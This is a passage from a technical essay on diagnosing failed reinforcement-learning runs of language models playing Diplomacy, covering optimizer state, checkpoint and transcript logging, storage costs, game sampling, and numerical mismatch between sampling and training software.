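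The optimizer state is easy to overlook because a model can play perfectly well without it. The Diplomacy runs used Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every trained weight: m, of the gradient, and v, of the squared gradient. It moves each weight by about

learning rate × m / √v

If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. After a restart without the saved averages, Adam computes m and v from a single gradient g, so m / √v becomes g / |g|, which is 1 or −1. Every weight with a nonzero gradient then moves by the full learning rate on the first step, however small the gradient is.

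### Keeping the failed run from its first steps

Training software doesn't keep most of these records unless the developer turns them on. In *Config Explanation*, the guide to the open-source training library verl, the checkpoint frequency is −1, which turns saving off, and the sampler's token probabilities are also off. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for another library, gives a default of one checkpoint every 500 steps, so a Diplomacy run that lasted 25 steps would have ended before the first one. Hugging Face's library also doesn't log the model's answers by default, and the option to log them covers only a sample.

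Both runs must have saved the same records at the same steps. A final checkpoint doesn't show which difference came first, and it doesn't give the developer a state from before the problem to restart from.

Summaries don't replace transcripts. Yan and colleagues asked for game summaries that quoted only messages and diary entries exactly, so they would lose the wording of a malformed tool call. With only those summaries, nobody could later check whether the failed model had misspelled finish_phase or never tried to call it.

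Neither run has to save activations, because a developer can recompute them. Gemma and its SAE are public and don't change, so running them over the same text next year should give nearly the same features. A better SAE may also exist by then.

Saved weights and random seeds don't guarantee that a rerun will produce the same transcripts. An outside model played the other six countries, and its provider may change or withdraw it. Even a single model working alone may not produce the same text twice. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B always chose its most likely token, so chance played no part. The sampling software produced "The problem states that there exist real numbers", but with the same weights, the training software would have put a colon and a line break after "states". In Diplomacy,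 one such change can alter a message, then the reply, then the rest of the game.

### What a transcript can lose

A file can contain the full text of a conversation without preserving the tokens the model wrote. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post about a training framework called Miles, describes several ways this happens. A model may write "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo". If the log keeps only the text, software that later splits it into tokens again will produce the single token "Hello". This changes the trained model's activations, so model diffing and attribution need the original token IDs. A reader model is unaffected because it has its own way of splitting text.

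Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into the text a model receives, can omit or alter what the model wrote. Qwen3's default template drops the model's reasoning from before the most recent user message. If the environment sends its updates as user messages, a developer who rebuilds a game from the message list may lose nearly all the reasoning. Templates can also change the spacing in tool calls. The safest record is therefore the exact sequence of input and output tokens at each turn.

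### Runs trained through an outside API

Yan and colleagues trained their model through another company's API, and chose Qwen3-235B because it was the most capable open-weight model available there. The saved games were enough to compare the runs, so they didn't need the provider to release the trained weights.

Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* describes three kinds of save for the company's training service, Tinker. The first holds the full training state, including the Adam optimizer's running averages, so a developer can restart the run from it. The second holds only the weights, for generating text. The third exports the weights for use elsewhere, which would make model diffing possible.

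Checkpoints on the service can have an expiry time, and the company's example sets it to 24 hours. Each step of a Diplomacy run took just under four hours, so that setting would have deleted a checkpoint from step 5 at around step 11, two steps after the two runs' rewards diverged.

### How much space the records take

The main analysis used 1,800 games of about 50,000 tokens each, or 90 million tokens. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so the games themselves are small:

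| What to store for 1,800 games | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 million × 4 bytes | 0.36 GB |
| Strongest features only | 6.03 billion × 6 bytes | 36 GB |
| All features on every token | 90 million × 262,000 × 2 bytes | 47,000 GB |

The middle row allows four bytes for each feature's index and two for its strength. It takes about 1,300 times less space than the last row, mainly because it leaves out the zeros.

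The researchers report that the sample takes up 114 GB, more than 300 times the size of the plain text. They describe this as the size of the trajectories, so repetition may explain part of the difference. Many systems save a separate record for every turn, each containing the whole conversation so far. For a game of 170 turns, the average record would hold about half the game, so the records would total 4.25 million tokens per game and about 31 GB of text for the sample. Token IDs and probabilities could account for the rest.

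The 114 GB could also include the saved features. Divided among 6.03 billion values, it comes to 19 bytes each, which is about enough to store the feature's number in eight bytes, the token's position in eight and the strength in two. In either case, a developer could store the text of all 6,400 games once in about 1.3 GB.

Checkpoints take more room, but LoRA makes them much smaller. For a 27-billion-weight model, verl's guide lists about 54 GiB for a full checkpoint and 150 MiB for the LoRA weights alone. Saving all 25 steps would take about 1.45 TB with full checkpoints, or 4 GB with LoRA. Adam's averages add two numbers per trained weight, so saving them at the same precision would bring the LoRA total to about 12 GB. Storing that much costs little compared with a $15,000 run, and it lets the developer restart from any step.

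### Sampling the games

Running Gemma over the games takes much more computing than storing them, so Yan and colleagues picked six of the eight groups at each step and six of the 16 games from each group. Processing 36 games instead of 128 cut the work by 72%.

A sample of this size will show common behaviours but may miss rare ones. If a model does something in 1% of its games, a step's sample has about a 70% chance (0.99³⁶) of containing no example, compared with 28% for all 128 games. Over a whole run, the sample would contain about nine examples, enough to show that the behaviour exists but not when it began.

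These calculations treat the games as independent. If something happens in only one group, perhaps because of how Germany plays there, the sample will leave that group out a quarter of the time. If it happens in a single game, the sample has only a 28% chance of including that game.

In reinforcement learning, a habit may start in a few rare games. If one run learned to use finish_phase from a few lucky games around step 5, a sample could easily have missed them. It makes sense to save every game, analyse a sample first, and then process all the games from the steps just before the runs diverge. A text search for tool calls takes so little compute that it can cover every game from the start.

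### When the sampling and training software disagree

Some failures start in the arithmetic, and the transcripts show only their effects. Most large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders. Computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the programs end up giving slightly different probabilities to the same token. If p is the training program's probability for a token and q is the sampler's, the gap is

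δ = log p − log q

The training program then calculates its updates as if it had written the text itself, which biases them.

The study behind the Qwen3-8B example measured the effect with a nearly ideal pair of runs. Its researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights on maths problems twice, changing only the sampler. One run used vLLM, a standard sampler, and the other used VeXact, a sampler they built whose probabilities match the training program's exactly.

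| Run | Training reward | Reward on separate test problems |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before its decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after its decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved at first, then declined after step 280. Replacing the sampler let the run succeed, so the mismatch was a root cause. Only one pair of runs was this size, but VeXact also kept training stable in a smaller model with three random seeds.

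No one has published a feature diff of these runs. It would probably show features for wrong, unfinished or garbled answers once the vLLM run had declined. Even accurate labels for those features could lead the developer to suspect the prompts or the reward, because no feature of the text represents a rounding difference. The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of an update before the optimizer scales it, became unstable along with the reward. Together with a plot of δ, it would point to the software much more directly.

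Some logs aren't sensitive enough to reveal a failure. In one of the vLLM runs, which used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while the estimated KL divergence between the updated model and the model before the update stayed almost flat. The researchers found the fault by calculating each token's contribution to the loss twice, once with p and once with q. The two results differed most for tokens from answers that scored below average. This comparison required both probabilities for every token.

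Averages can also hide the few tokens that cause a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but as low as 0.01 in the training program, while the typical gap elsewhere in the same answer was about 0.001. The model's developers often traced a collapse to one or a few such tokens. The number of answers containing a token with a gap above 0.4 rose along with entropy and the gradient norm. A developer should therefore log the largest gap in each batch as well as the mean.

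The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A tiny rounding difference can make the two programs choose different experts, and the difference then carries through the remaining layers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how the resulting disagreement affects the ratio of the probabilities:

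p / q = p + (1 − p)e^ε

Here ε is the difference between the training program's log-odds for a token and the sampler's, where the odds are the token's probability divided by the probability of everything else. Suppose the training program gives a token three times the odds that the sampler does, so e^ε = 3. The ratio of the two probabilities is an alarming 2 if the training program's probability p is 0.5, but the same disagreement gives a ratio of only 1.02 if p is 0.99. Yu and colleagues measured the spread of ε and found that it changed by less than a factor of two between very confident and very uncertain tokens. A developer can therefore use one threshold for ε on all tokens, but calculating ε requires both probabilities, so saving only their ratio isn't enough.

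### Learning rates, variety and variance

A high learning rate can make the mismatch worse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on maths at a learning rate of 0.000001. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, as the gap between the two programs grew and the gradient norm rose. With the same software and a tenth of the learning rate, the gap stayed small. Several standard corrections for the mismatch only delayed the collapse, but one prevented it. The run may have had two root causes, since either a lower learning rate or the right correction would have prevented the collapse.

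An early sign of this failure did appear in the text when the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 3,000 around step 100. A feature diff against a stable run might pick up the extra reasoning 200 steps before the collapse, and a developer might respond by penalising long answers. Length does matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that the upper limit on the error in the update grows with the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold. But they stabilised training by repeatedly halving the learning rate after the surge, without penalising length, so a developer could have taken the longer answers as a useful warning but could not have told from them which setting to change.

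A loss of variety is easy to miss in a feature diff. Suppose a threat feature is active in eight of the 16 games in every group. After a collapse in entropy, the games in each group become nearly identical, and the feature is active in all 16 games of half the groups and none of the others. Its overall frequency is 50% before and after, so a ranking by frequency shows no change. A developer could find the problem by measuring how much each feature varies within groups, but the entropy log shows it sooner and takes almost no extra computation. Hugging Face's library records entropy automatically, along with the share of answers in groups where every reward is the same.

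Agents that use tools can have another hidden problem. The size of an update depends partly on the ratio w between a token's probability in the current model and in a reference model. After a tool call, the agent often reaches situations that the reference model finds unlikely, which can make some ratios very large. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that these extreme ratios grew steadily after tool calls while loss, reward, entropy and average KL divergence looked stable. The logs that revealed this were the 95th percentile of |log w|, calculated separately for text before and after tool calls, and the effective sample size:

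(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²)

With 100 tokens of equal weight, the effective sample size is 100. If one token has a weight of 20 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, it falls to about 28, and that one token strongly influences the update. Microsoft's experiments were small and the post gives trends instead of effect sizes, so it is hard to know how often such uneven weights ruin a run. A feature diff would probably find nothing until the unstable updates had changed the model's behaviour.

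A developer can reconstruct some of these logs afterwards. If the sampler drew from the model's full range of tokens at the standard temperature of 1, the average of −log q over the saved tokens estimates entropy. To estimate divergence from the starting model, the developer has to run both the checkpoint and the starting model over the saved tokens and average the difference in their log-probabilities. This may be necessary because Hugging Face's library logs that divergence only when training includes a penalty for it. The penalty is off by default, and the Diplomacy runs didn't use it. To recover a gradient norm, the developer has to repeat the training step.

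Yan and colleagues don't publish these logs for the failed Diplomacy run. Its model is a mixture of experts, the kind most prone to mismatch, so a numerical fault could have damaged both its tool calls and its strategy. Comparing the two runs' gradient norms and token probabilities over the first nine steps would take far less computing than a feature diff. If these values diverged before step 6, the software and settings would be the first things to check. If they stayed close, the evidence that finish_phase caused the failure would be stronger.
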